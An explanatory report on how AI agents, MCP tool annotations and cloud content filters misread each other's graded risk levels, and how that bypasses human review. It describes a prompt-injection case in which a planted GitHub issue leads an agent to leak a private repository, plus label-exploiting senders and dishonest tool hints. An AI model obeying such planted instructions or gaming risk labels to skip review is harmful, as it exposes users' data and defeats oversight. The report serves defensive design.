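# When one AI agent system misreads another's risk levels

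## What a risk level says, and how two systems can read it differently

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the result. It acts through tools, which are functions or outside services such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Each use of a tool is a tool call. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, uses the term "multi-agent system" wherever several agents can affect what the others do or know. A common arrangement is a pipeline, in which one agent might sort customers' complaints, another work out what the company owes and a third pay it.

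People cannot check every step of such a pipeline, so the systems in it pass short judgments along with the work, such as "medium risk", "high severity" or "reviewed". A graded oversight signal is a judgment of this kind, drawn from an ordered set of levels, that the receiving system uses to decide how much caution, checking or human approval something needs. The levels and their definitions make up a scale. The sender is the system that assigns and transmits a level, and the receiver is the system that reads the level and acts on it.

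A receiver can usually proceed, proceed and log the action, stop to ask a person, or refuse. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk and using the rating to trigger an automatic check or a handover to a human. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter between an agent and its tools that separates an action's risk level from the verdict on it. The filter has five risk levels (none, low, medium, high, critical) and four verdicts (allow, warn, block, review). Actions with the verdict "allow" or "warn" run, while "review" sends the action to a person or a second policy. Under either design, a difference of one risk level can determine whether a human sees the action.

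### Order without distance

Levels of this sort are ordinal, meaning they only rank risks. "High" is worse than "medium", and "medium" is worse than "low", but the labels don't specify how much worse, or whether the two gaps are equal. Replacing the labels with numbers doesn't add this information by itself. A 4 on a five-point risk scale need not be twice as bad as a 2, and an average of such numbers may be meaningless.

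An anchor is a stated fact, threshold or example that fixes what a risk level means. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale anchored by examples. To compare two ways of supervising Claude Code, its coding agent, the company had a model grade the harm done in past sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Someone unfamiliar with the scale can use these examples to place a new case at least roughly, whereas the numbers alone would only show which cases are worse.

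Many scales specify less than this. OpenAI's guide lists factors for rating a tool's risk (whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is involved) but gives no cut-points, the boundaries between levels. It says "large refunds" should trigger human oversight but leaves each builder to decide what counts as large. That is sensible advice for a single company, since a $500 refund may be routine for an airline and alarming for a café, but it causes difficulty when a rating is used outside the company that chose the cut-points.

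### One batch of refunds, two scales

Suppose agent A grades transactions by possible loss. Losses under $10,000 are low risk, losses from $10,000 to $1 million are medium, and larger losses are high. Agent B, built by a different team, uses the same three labels, but its medium runs from $100 to $5,000 and its high covers anything above that. Agent B asks a person only when the risk is high.

| Possible loss | Level on A's scale | Level on B's scale | B's response by its own scale |
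|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | low | low | proceeds |
| $2,000 | low | medium | proceeds |
| $6,000 | low | high | asks a person |
| $40,000 | medium | high | asks a person |
| $2 million | high | high | asks a person |

A sends B a batch of refunds worth $40,000 and marks it "medium", which is correct under A's definitions. B's rule for "medium" is to proceed, so it pays out the whole batch without human review, even though its own definitions require review at $5,000. This is under-reading, in which the receiver treats something as needing less caution than its own definitions require.

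Later B sends A a $6,000 transaction marked "high", which is again correct on B's scale. On A's scale, "high" means a loss above $1 million, so A over-reads the label, the same mistake in the other direction. It halts and waits for a person to deal with a transaction that its own definitions would class as low.

The two agents have in effect applied a mapping, a rule that assigns to each level of one scale a level of another. Nobody chose their mapping, which matches each word to the identical word. The table also shows that A never grades a sum higher than B does, so A's labels are either right or too lenient by B's scale, and B's labels are either right or too strict by A's. The errors in each direction therefore will not average out over many messages. If B relies on A's label, it will pay up to $1 million unattended, 200 times its own limit.

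B would have caught the batch if its rule had used the amount instead of the label. But labels are meant to save the receiver from checking such details itself, and many of the risks agents grade, such as the chance that a document contains private data, have no dollar amount to check.

### What each mistake costs

Under-reading a risk level allows whatever harm the skipped check would have prevented. Between companies, that harm can be hard to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed money or data across an organizational boundary, the originating company cannot reverse the act alone and has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law. The companies may also discover the harm late, because A's log shows a correct grade and B's log shows a correctly applied rule, so neither company sees an error until someone notices that money is missing.

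A single over-reading does comparatively little harm. The pipeline waits while a person spends a few minutes considering the $6,000, then resumes work. Repeated over-readings do more harm, because people who get a stream of needless requests begin to approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic has since measured this. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that proves little alone, since most prompts probably concern safe and routine commands. So the company hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and fell to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

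Anthropic published these numbers in support of a product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people with something to lose may well be more careful. The decline within sessions matters more here than the overall rate. It fits the idea that prompts use up attention, but testers also get tired late in a long session, and the study did not separate the two effects. The same users do seem to pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

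If needless prompts do wear people down, over-reading eventually produces the same result as under-reading. A person who has dismissed forty false alarms from B is likely to dismiss the forty-first, even if it is real. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load by risk tier and letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest. This remedy also depends on risk levels, so if sender and receiver define the tiers differently, reviewers will spend their time on the wrong cases.

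### How two scales come to differ

Cut-points are the most obvious difference, and the only one in the refund example. Real scales can also use the same name for different quantities. *AgentRiskBOM* is a format for listing what an agent can do and what could go wrong with it. It grades an agent's tools in tiers up to T5, grades its autonomy separately, and adds an overall score out of 100 with named bands. When *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) applied the format to 13 agents, seven fell into its high-risk quadrant, which is for agents with both considerable autonomy and dangerous tools. Only one reached the "High" band of the overall score, and none reached "Critical". Both results are correct, but a system that receives only the words "high risk" cannot determine whether they refer to the quadrant or the score band. Two systems that measure risk in dollars can also differ in what they measure. One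 that grades batches would treat 800 refunds of $50 as a $40,000 risk, while one that grades single payments would treat each refund as a $50 risk.

Numbered scales may run in opposite directions. In *AgentRiskBOM*, a higher tier number means a more dangerous tool, while many support desks give their most urgent tickets a 1. If one system sends only the number to another whose five-point scale runs the opposite way, a 3 keeps its meaning but 1 and 5 swap meanings, so the most serious cases get the least attention.

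The number of levels matters even when two systems use the same words. "High" is the top of OpenAI's three ratings but the second-highest of Yang's five. A receiver with five levels that blocks at "critical" and only warns at "high" would never block anything from a three-level sender, however dangerous, because the sender's scale ends at "high".

Definitions also don't specify whose losses count or in what setting. A possible loss of $40,000 is negligible to a large retailer but could bankrupt a small supplier, and an agent that grades risk for its owner may ignore what the owner's customers stand to lose. On Anthropic's harm scale, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, but the same command run on a disposable copy would belong near 0.

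Two systems can also differ on what action a label calls for. *AgentRiskBOM* describes its high-risk quadrant as "a review-priority signal" and expressly not a safety verdict, so the label is a reason to look at an agent sooner. A receiver that blocks everything labelled "high" would shut down agents that the sender only wanted someone to examine. "Reviewed" is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean in one company that a person approved the item and in another that an automatic scan finished.

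A missing label is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the sender looked and found no risk or that nobody looked. AgentTrust avoids this ambiguity internally by making "none" a level that the system has to assign. If its evaluator crashes or cannot reach the model that serves as judge, the verdict defaults to "review" with a confidence of at most 0.3. But a receiver that reads an empty field as "none" treats a failure to check as a finding of no risk.

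Finally, scales change over time. If B's owners raise the lower limit of "high" from $5,000 to $20,000 in March, a $12,000 payment that was "high" in February is "medium" in April, and a partner whose software uses the old definitions will see no sign of the change. One precaution is to send a scale identifier with the level, a field that specifies the scale and ideally its version. This lets a receiver detect a foreign or outdated scale, but translating the level is a separate problem.

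### Correct labels, wrong readings

None of these differences requires anyone to lie or make a mistake. If A had known that the refund batch could lose $2 million and marked it "medium" to get it through, that would be deception. If A had misread the total by a factor of a hundred, that would be misjudgment. To distinguish both from a difference of scales, a careful person can rate the same case using the sender's definitions. If that person would choose a different level, the sender is at fault. If they would choose the same one, the label was right and the problem arose between the sender and the receiver. This distinction matters in practice because making A more honest or more accurate would not have stopped B from paying.

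Misjudged risk levels are common. Yang reports that AgentTrust's rules reached the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 benchmark scenarios, but the expected risk level in only 73.7%. The system therefore chose the right verdict with the wrong level in at least a fifth of the scenarios. This does little harm inside AgentTrust, because neighboring levels often lead to the same verdict. A receiver that imports only the level and applies its own rule loses this protection, and may compound the sender's error by reading the level on a different scale.

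*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic drift" for agents that come to understand key words differently over many exchanges, whereas A and B disagree from the first message. An honest difference in meaning can be hard to distinguish from deception. Reid and colleagues note that the security group OWASP treats differences of meaning between agents as something an attacker could exploit. For example, a sender who knows that B asks a person only at "high" could mislead B with true labels by deliberately using A's scale.

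*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, illustrates a misreading in which neither agent is trying to deceive the other. One agent manages a city's electrical grid during a blackout while another writes the public announcements. The grid agent reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that the substation is out of danger of a cascading failure but still fragile and unable to carry a full load. The communications agent, which works from crisis-communication templates, takes "stable" to mean fixed. It tells residents that power is back and that they can use it as normal. Thousands of appliances come on together, and the overloaded substation fails again, worse than before.

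This example is constructed, and no utility has reported such an event, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how often it does. The sender used the word correctly by its own standards, as A did with "medium". The 2025 report covers only agents that one organization configures and controls, so even agents with the same owner may not share definitions.

The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues calls the underlying condition semantic divergence, which exists when agents on two sides of an exchange share vocabulary, such as field names, status flags or units, but attach different operational meanings to it. They class it as a risk factor, meaning that it makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. The failure occurs when the receiver acts on its own interpretation. They call this failure silent because each agent behaves correctly according to its own understanding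 of the terms.

To prevent bad communication between agents, Reid and colleagues usually recommend a schema, a fixed form with named fields in place of free text. Schemas work well against omissions. In another invented case from the report, a booking agent stops and asks when it finds the departure airport blank, where a paragraph of prose would have let it guess. But any validator will accept "medium" in a risk field, even if the two systems mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues concede this limitation and propose that organizations define key terms in the agreement between them. Systems bound by such an agreement form a domain of interpretation, the set of systems that have settled what particular label values mean.

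How often this happens today is uncertain. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report seldom connected agents to one another by design, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents. When one agent did pass a customer to another, it typically sent the entire original request, which left little to misread. A level sent alone lacks that context, and a receiver without the sender's definitions has to use its own. Experiments such as *EAIR* (2026) have begun to study failures between language-model agents directly.

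## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The host is the application a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude Desktop. It runs one or more clients, each connected to a single server, which is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. Users often combine servers from several makers, so a developer who describes a tool's risks may never have heard of the application that will act on the description.

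Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each of their tools. Each hint is a graded oversight signal with only two levels.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, where false means that it only adds | true |
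| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | true |

A client should give a missing hint its default value. The defaults describe a worst-case tool, one that changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to run twice, and reaches the outside world. In principle, this rule determines how to read a missing hint.

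### From hint to decision

A March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. The client has already fetched the server's list of tools, which includes `delete_file`, with a description, the arguments it accepts and a `destructiveHint` of true. The language model picks this tool and fills in the file names. Before sending the call, the client checks the hints and, because the tool is marked destructive, shows the user a dialog listing the files to be deleted. If the user agrees, the client sends the call, the server deletes the files, and the client passes the server's reply to the model. The client might have skipped the dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted server.

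The other two hints are useful after a call as well as before it. The client can use idempotentHint to decide whether to retry a failed call, and a true openWorldHint is a reason to check the result for untrusted content.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it lets each application design its own way of asking for approval. The client also decides whether and how to act on the hints the server supplies.

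Even two clients from OpenAI use the annotations differently. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats any tool without readOnlyHint as a write, and writes need the user's confirmation by default. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses more of the hints. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes its rules. A read-only tool is low risk and may run without approval. A tool that is not read-only and may be destructive is high risk and always needs approval. Any other tool is "medium risk" if it is open-world and "moderate risk" if it isn't, and another program could not tell from those names which risk is higher. A tool that creates a new project, accurately marked as non-destructive and closed-world, therefore needs confirmation in ChatGPT by default, while in Codex the outcome depends on the standard approval policy.

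Clients also use the hints for things other than approval. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how Codex runs read-only tools in parallel, and reports that Claude Code dispatches them at roughly double the rate. Vaughan hopes the speed will persuade more developers to annotate their tools, which few do now. The speed could also encourage developers to label a tool read-only when they are unsure, for example because it logs every lookup.

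The cautious defaults work only if clients apply them, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they do so. Many servers send no hints at all. *Quick Fix*, by the developer Nick Taylor, describes a server whose tools only fetched articles from a website. ChatGPT, a strict client, displayed all of them as write tools until Taylor added the hints. Over-reading risk in this way is a nuisance, but a client that treated tools without hints as harmless would run an unlabelled delete tool without asking.

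### Honest servers, different meanings

Of the four hints, openWorldHint depends most on who is reading it. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, from the protocol's own software library, classifies web search as open and an agent's memory as closed. Most business software falls between the two. The maintainers concede that the boundary depends on where the server runs, so "external" can mean outside the company's network in one deployment and outside a single computer in another.

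The sales-software company Outreach takes the second view. Its *Tool Annotations* marks all its tools as open-world because they contact Outreach's own backend. OpenAI's *Reference* takes nearly the opposite view, that a bounded private account does not become open-world merely because another company hosts it. *Add open world hints for tools*, a pull request by the GitHub developer omgitsads, suggests a third meaning. It would apply the hint to tools that return content written by users, since such content may be untrustworthy.

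These differences can change what an agent is able to do. The maintainers suggest that a company might block open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. Under that rule, an agent that looked up one customer in Outreach could not look up a second, because the first lookup accessed private data and every Outreach tool is marked open-world. The opposite error can occur with a private mailbox, whose server could reasonably set openWorldHint to false under OpenAI's definition even though the mailbox contains messages from strangers. A client that uses the hint to decide which results to screen for hostile instructions would not screen those messages.

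OpenAI has also changed its definition of an open-world tool. In May 2026 the definition covered tools that publish content or reach outside the user's account. By November it covered tools that access the public internet or open-ended external entities, even if they only read. A tool that posts announcements in a company's private workspace was probably open-world in May, because it publishes, and probably isn't now. The hint has no scale identifier to show which definition its author used. MCP requests do include a protocol version, but it wouldn't reflect this change, which OpenAI made in its own documentation.

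The other hints have similar problems. Sending an email only adds something, so destructiveHint should be false under the protocol's wording. OpenAI's *Define tools* calls for true when the result is irreversible or hard to reverse, as it is with a sent email. By Vaughan's account of Codex, that choice determines whether approval is always necessary. A tool that checks a customer's address with an outside data company modifies nothing, so it is read-only under the protocol's definition, but OpenAI's reference doesn't count tools that send data outside the conversation as read-only.

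OpenAI checks the hints in apps that developers submit to it. One developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection notice that requires an explicit true or false for each hint and a justification based on the tool's behavior. Such reviews could make hints more consistent inside ChatGPT. But other clients may also use the same server, and they then receive hints that its developer chose to satisfy OpenAI.

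### What one tool's label leaves out

Each hint applies to a whole tool, even if the tool can do several things. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of `manage_files`, which can both read and delete files. Because its hints are fixed in advance, the tool must be marked as destructive even when an agent is only using it to read. Users then get needless prompts, and models may avoid the tool.

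SEP-1862 (Specification Enhancement Proposal) would let the client request new hints before each call. The client would send the tool's name and the intended arguments, such as the action "read", and the server would return hints for that operation alone, in this case read-only and not destructive. OpenAI's simpler solution is to advise developers to split operations with different risks into separate tools. Either approach gives the client a more precise label, but the label still depends on the server's definition of "destructive".

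More precise labels would not help with risks that arise from several tools together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, so an agent with all three may follow the attacker's instructions and send out the private data.

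In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) traces such an attack through GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public code repository. An attacker has planted an issue requesting a chapter about the author and the author's other projects. The agent lists the user's repositories, reads a private one and copies what it finds into the public one. Every tool in this chain could carry accurate hints. A client that lets read-only tools run freely would first ask the user at the last step, when the agent is about to edit a file in the public repository, where the user has just asked it to work.

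Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCPHunt* that an agent can leak passwords or access keys without an attacker's involvement, by faithfully combining tools from several servers whose permissions are harmless individually. The protocol's maintainers likewise describe risk as a property of the whole session of work rather than of any one server.

### A sensitivity level that only rises

SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. A server could mark a result's sensitivity as low, medium or high, flag it as private or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. It could also label each item separately in a mixed result, such as a page of search hits.

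These labels would then follow the data through the session. As the MCP Blog (2026) summarizes the rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and a yes-or-no flag that any result turns on stays on. The first rule amounts to taking a maximum:

session level after a result = the higher of (session level before it, the result's own level)

The rule suits ordinal levels because it uses only their ranking. The order in which results arrive doesn't affect the final level. But the rule works only if all the labels come from the same scale.

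Suppose an agent at a clinic uses two servers. The clinic's wiki grades public pages as low, staff-only pages as medium and passwords as high. A booking server from another company grades opening hours as low, patients' appointments as medium and diagnoses as high. The clinic's administrator configured the client with the wiki in mind, so the agent may email medium material to all staff but must ask a person before sending anything high. The agent may therefore email patients' appointments to all staff without asking, although the administrator would class them as high.

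| Result | Label sent | Session level from labels | Level by the client's definitions | Session level by those definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours (booking) | low | low | low | low |
| Staff phone list (wiki) | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| A patient's appointments (booking) | medium | medium | high | high |
| Public parking map (wiki) | low | medium | low | high |

The agent now drafts a summary for the staff mailing list. Because the labels put the session at medium, the email goes out with the patient's appointments in it. Under the client's own definitions, the session reached high at the third step, so a person should have seen the draft. Taking the maximum of the two labels doesn't correct the underestimate, because both are medium.

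An administrator thinking of the booking server might instead require approval at medium. Under the rule, overestimating the risk of the staff phone list once would then keep the session at medium for the rest of the session. If the agent went on to send 30 routine messages, the user would face 30 approval prompts.

Comparing the two medium results, the phone list and the appointments, might also show that a colleague is a patient, which neither shows alone. The maximum rises only when a higher label arrives, whereas in some other schemes the level rises with each exchange.

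Naming the kind of data in a result would help clients judge its risk. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a draft Python implementation of SEP-1913 posted by Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811), lets servers declare categories such as credentials, financial data and health information covered by the US privacy law HIPAA. A client that knows a result is a health record can assign its own risk level, whatever the booking company means by "medium".

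The proposal has not become part of the protocol. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1862 as drafts. The group can only make recommendations. In late November, neither proposal was listed as accepted or final in the protocol's index. The latest revision of the specification, dated July 28, 2026, did not change the four hints.

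SEP-1913 relies on sessions, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), that revision removed them from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. A host can still keep a running sensitivity level, but it has to define when a session begins and ends. One host might reset the level with each conversation and another with each task, so the same labels could lead to different levels.

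### Enforcing labels at a gateway

Ntousakis's thesis proposes SAMOS, a system that enforces labels at a gateway through which all tool calls pass. Each tool has a high or low label for the confidentiality of what it reads, and another for the places it writes to. A session normally starts at low, and the gateway updates the session's level after each call. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issues marks the session as public. When the planted instructions send the agent to a private repository, the gateway blocks the call, so the private data never reaches the agent.

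This one case study shows that the design can stop a known attack, but not how often SAMOS would block legitimate work, such as fixing a public bug using private notes. SAMOS also has the `manage_files` problem, since one GitHub tool reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool or having it return a label with each result.

The thesis assumes that tools are trustworthy and behave correctly, so it does not cover dishonest servers. Ntousakis still lists inconsistency between deployments as a limitation, because people have to write the labels by hand. Even with only two levels, two developers can disagree about which one a staff directory belongs in. SAMOS partly remedies this by letting the organization that runs the gateway change the labels. A company could regrade every tool by its own definitions, but it would have to do that work itself.

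### The dispute over untrusted hints

Most of the argument over annotations has been about whether servers describe their tools honestly. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

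As a compromise, the specification calls the annotations hints, requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. In the protocol's TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* comes close to Hosmer's position by stating that clients should never base decisions about using tools on hints from untrusted servers.

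In their March 2026 post, the maintainers accept much of the objection. They agree that hints cannot protect against a server that supplies false ones, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They argue for keeping the hints because a company that runs its own servers can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, and a policy engine can combine them with other evidence so that no single hint has to be reliable.

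That is a reasonable answer for companies that distinguish between servers. But the maintainers also report that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions, so many clients may trust servers that nobody has examined.

Trusting a server also doesn't ensure that a client understands its hints. Outreach has no evident reason to mislead anyone when it marks its tools as open-world, but a client that rightly trusts the company can still misread the hint. Trust may even make a misreading more harmful, because a client that trusts the server can skip asking the user about a consequential call on the basis of the hint. A client that distrusts the server asks about every such call, so a misread hint changes little.

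Companies that control both the client and the server can avoid misread risk levels by agreeing on definitions. MCP already lets them attach custom fields to a tool under a name that includes their web domain, which shows whose definitions apply. An ordinary client will ignore a field it doesn't recognize, so it won't misread the label, but it also won't act on it.

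## Content-safety levels from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Many AI agents pass the text they read and write through a content filter, which checks it for hate, threats, sexual material and other harms. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each offer a filter with the language models on their cloud platforms, and all three grade text as "low", "medium" or "high". These vendors assign the levels centrally and publish definitions, whereas the Model Context Protocol leaves developers to decide whether a tool is destructive. An engineer can look up the vendors' definitions, but an agent on another platform may receive only the word for the level, without its definition.

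These filters can now run while an agent is working. Microsoft lets agent developers scan the user's request, a tool call the agent is about to make, the tool's response and the final answer. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has released checks that developers can run at any step (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The developer's own code then blocks the step, retries it, logs it or lets it through.

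### Severity, probability and confidence

Severity is how much harm a text would do if it were what it appears to be. Probability is how likely the text is to belong in a harmful category. Confidence, strictly speaking, is a classifier's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

A neighborhood forum post that says "There's a surprise waiting for everyone at the hospital tonight" is almost certainly about a party, but it could be a bomb threat. The probability of a threat is low, but its severity would be very high. Another post, "You are so stupid", is plainly an insult and does little damage, so its probability is high and its severity is low. The hospital post therefore comes first when the two are sorted by severity, but second when they are sorted by probability.

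Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up" to show how probability differs from severity. The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although many readers would consider the second more severe.

Probability and confidence are harder to separate. A classifier that labels a post hateful with 95% confidence is also giving it a 95% probability of being hateful. The difference is clearer for scores near 50%. If a phrase appears thousands of times in the training data and half of those uses are threats, a 50% probability is well supported. The classifier might also produce 50% for slang that wasn't in its training data, but that score would reflect a lack of information.

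In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, high confidence that a statement is hateful means a high likelihood that it is, so Amazon's "confidence" is close to what Google calls probability. "Low confidence" therefore means that the text is probably harmless, but it sounds as if the classifier is unsure and a person should look. A receiver that sends uncertain cases to a reviewer could mistakenly send a great many ordinary messages too.

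### What each vendor grades

Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind Microsoft's filters, grades content by severity, which Microsoft defines as "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". The service gives text a level from 0 to 7, and can merge neighboring levels so that only 0, 2, 4 and 6 remain. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, labels severity as safe, low, medium or high.

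Microsoft also gives an example text for every level in every category, which makes its definitions more concrete than those of most scales that agents use. In *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, "I hate you" is a 2 for hate, "Some people just need to be slapped" is a 3 for violence, and a plan to blow up a hospital is a 7.

The anchors also show how narrow the definition is. Microsoft illustrates low-severity self-harm content with a message from someone who is having thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The grade is reasonable because the message would do little harm to other readers. But a company that runs a support line would surely want a person to see it at once, and a receiver that reads "low" as "not urgent" would leave it in the queue.

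Google's ratings differ by product. The Gemini developer service rates and blocks content only by the probability that it is harmful. The version for business customers gives each text a probability score and a severity score, both from 0 to 1, and sorts each score into negligible, low, medium or high. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, this version's default method blocks a response if either score reaches the threshold. Its web console uses only probability.

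If the classifier scored the two forum posts as described above, the default method would therefore stop both at a medium threshold, the hospital message for its severity and the insult for its probability. The same threshold in the console would stop only the insult. For models older than Gemini 1.5, Google Cloud's default used probability alone.

Even within one Google result, "medium" has different cut-points for probability and severity. One of Google Cloud's sample outputs gives a response a harassment probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, and labels both "medium". Another sample labels a severity score of 0.28 "low" and a probability score of 0.23 "negligible".

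Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has long graded confidence as none, low, medium or high. InvokeGuardrailChecks, which Amazon added in June 2026, returns numbers instead. It gives a severity score for harmful content and a confidence score for personal data, such as email addresses, both between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2.

A developer could reasonably read the new severity score as an estimate of harm or as a measure of how well the content matches a category. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* describes the score as a measure of the content itself, "not the certainty of the underlying model". But the same post defines it as how strongly the content matches the filter's criteria, which is closer to probability. It also suggests using the checks to "block high-confidence threats". In one of its examples, a request for help hacking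 a bank scores 0.6 for violence. Hacking a bank isn't violent, so the score looks more like a partial match with the category than an estimate of harm.

The categories differ as well. Microsoft has a category for self-harm, which neither Amazon's filter nor Google's adjustable one lists separately. Amazon grades insults and misconduct, while Google has harassment and dangerous content. A receiver may therefore have no category that matches the level it was sent, even if it knows exactly what the sender measured.

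### "High" as a result and as a setting

A result is the level a filter assigns to a text, and a setting is the level an administrator chooses to determine what the filter blocks. All three vendors use the same words for both, although a high result always calls for more caution and a high setting may not.

Amazon lets the administrator set a filter strength. High strength blocks everything the filter classifies as harmful with low, medium or high confidence, while low strength blocks only the high-confidence cases. Google and Microsoft instead let the administrator set a threshold, the lowest result that the filter will block. A high threshold blocks only high results, so it is the most permissive setting short of turning the filter off. Google's name for this setting, `block_only_high`, is clear, and its AI Studio tool labels it "Block few".

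| Service | Vendor's words for results | What they measure | "High" as a result | "High" as a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | safe, low, medium, high | severity | the content is severely harmful | blocks only high results |
| Gemini developer service | negligible, low, medium, high | probability | the content is very likely harmful | blocks only high results |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, default method | negligible, low, medium, high, once for each score | probability and severity | very likely harmful or severely harmful, depending on the field | blocks if either result is high |
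| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, classic filter | none, low, medium, high | confidence | the content is very likely harmful | blocks low, medium and high results |

Suppose a company moves an assistant from Bedrock to Foundry and keeps its filters set to "High". That is the strictest setting on Bedrock but the loosest active one on Foundry, so the assistant can now show users anything up to medium severity. One of Microsoft's medium examples advises the reader to travel to another city and shoot a stranger. The reverse move would make a permissive filter strict, and users would complain within days. Users don't complain in the same way when a filter becomes too loose, so the company may take much longer to notice that mistake.

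Microsoft's current documentation makes this mistake easier because it reverses the labels for the low and high settings. Microsoft describes the low setting as flagging content "at low severity and higher", but labels it the least restrictive. It labels the high setting the most restrictive, although that setting flags only the most severe content. Microsoft repeats the reversal in its setup guide, where it advises administrators to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and adjust downward later.

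The descriptions of what each setting does are probably correct, and the labels are probably wrong. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, for the older version of the portal, describes the strictest configuration as the one that filters at low, medium and high. Microsoft's AI features for Windows apps likewise return only the mildest content at a low setting. An administrator who trusted the labels would end up with the weakest filter while believing it was the strongest.

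The same confusion arises when people compare filters. In an example from Microsoft, a model has its violence setting at high, and an agent built on that model has it at low. The agent's settings replace the model's. The change from high to low looks like weaker protection, but according to the described behavior, it makes the filter stricter for the user's requests and the final answers. The agent also has no violence check on tool calls or tool responses, so violent content can pass between the agent and its tools whatever the level.

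On Amazon's platform, software can confuse a filter's result with its setting even if the administrator understands both. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* describes a record with one field for the filter's confidence and another for its strength, each of which can be none, low, medium or high. At low strength the filter blocks only high-confidence content, so every record of a block at that strength lists confidence as "high" and strength as "low". A program that forwards the wrong field will report "low" for content that the filter flagged with high confidence. AWS's guide also calls the confidence levels "strength levels", which makes the two fields easier to confuse. System logs can be misread in a similar way, because many give the most urgent events the lowest numbers.

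### Forwarding "low" to another platform

Suppose the neighborhood forum uses two agents. Agent A, which runs on Bedrock, screens each new post and sends it to Agent B with the highest confidence level that Amazon's filter assigned. Agent B runs on Foundry and publishes the posts. By default, Microsoft's filter allows low-severity content and blocks medium and high. B's developer has copied this rule, except that B holds the medium and high posts for a moderator instead of blocking them.

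The hospital post arrives first, and Amazon's filter classifies it as violent with low confidence. That is reasonable, because most such messages are about parties. A forwards the label "low", which B's rule treats as mild material, so B publishes the post. If the writer did mean a bomb, Microsoft's definitions would rate the post as high severity, and a moderator should have seen it before B published it.

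The next post is "You are so stupid". Amazon's filter labels it an insult with high confidence, A forwards "high", and B holds the post for a moderator. Microsoft uses nearly the same sentence as an example of low severity, so B has over-read the risk and, by its own definitions, should have let the post through. Rude posts are far more common than veiled threats on most forums, so the moderators would spend their day on insults.

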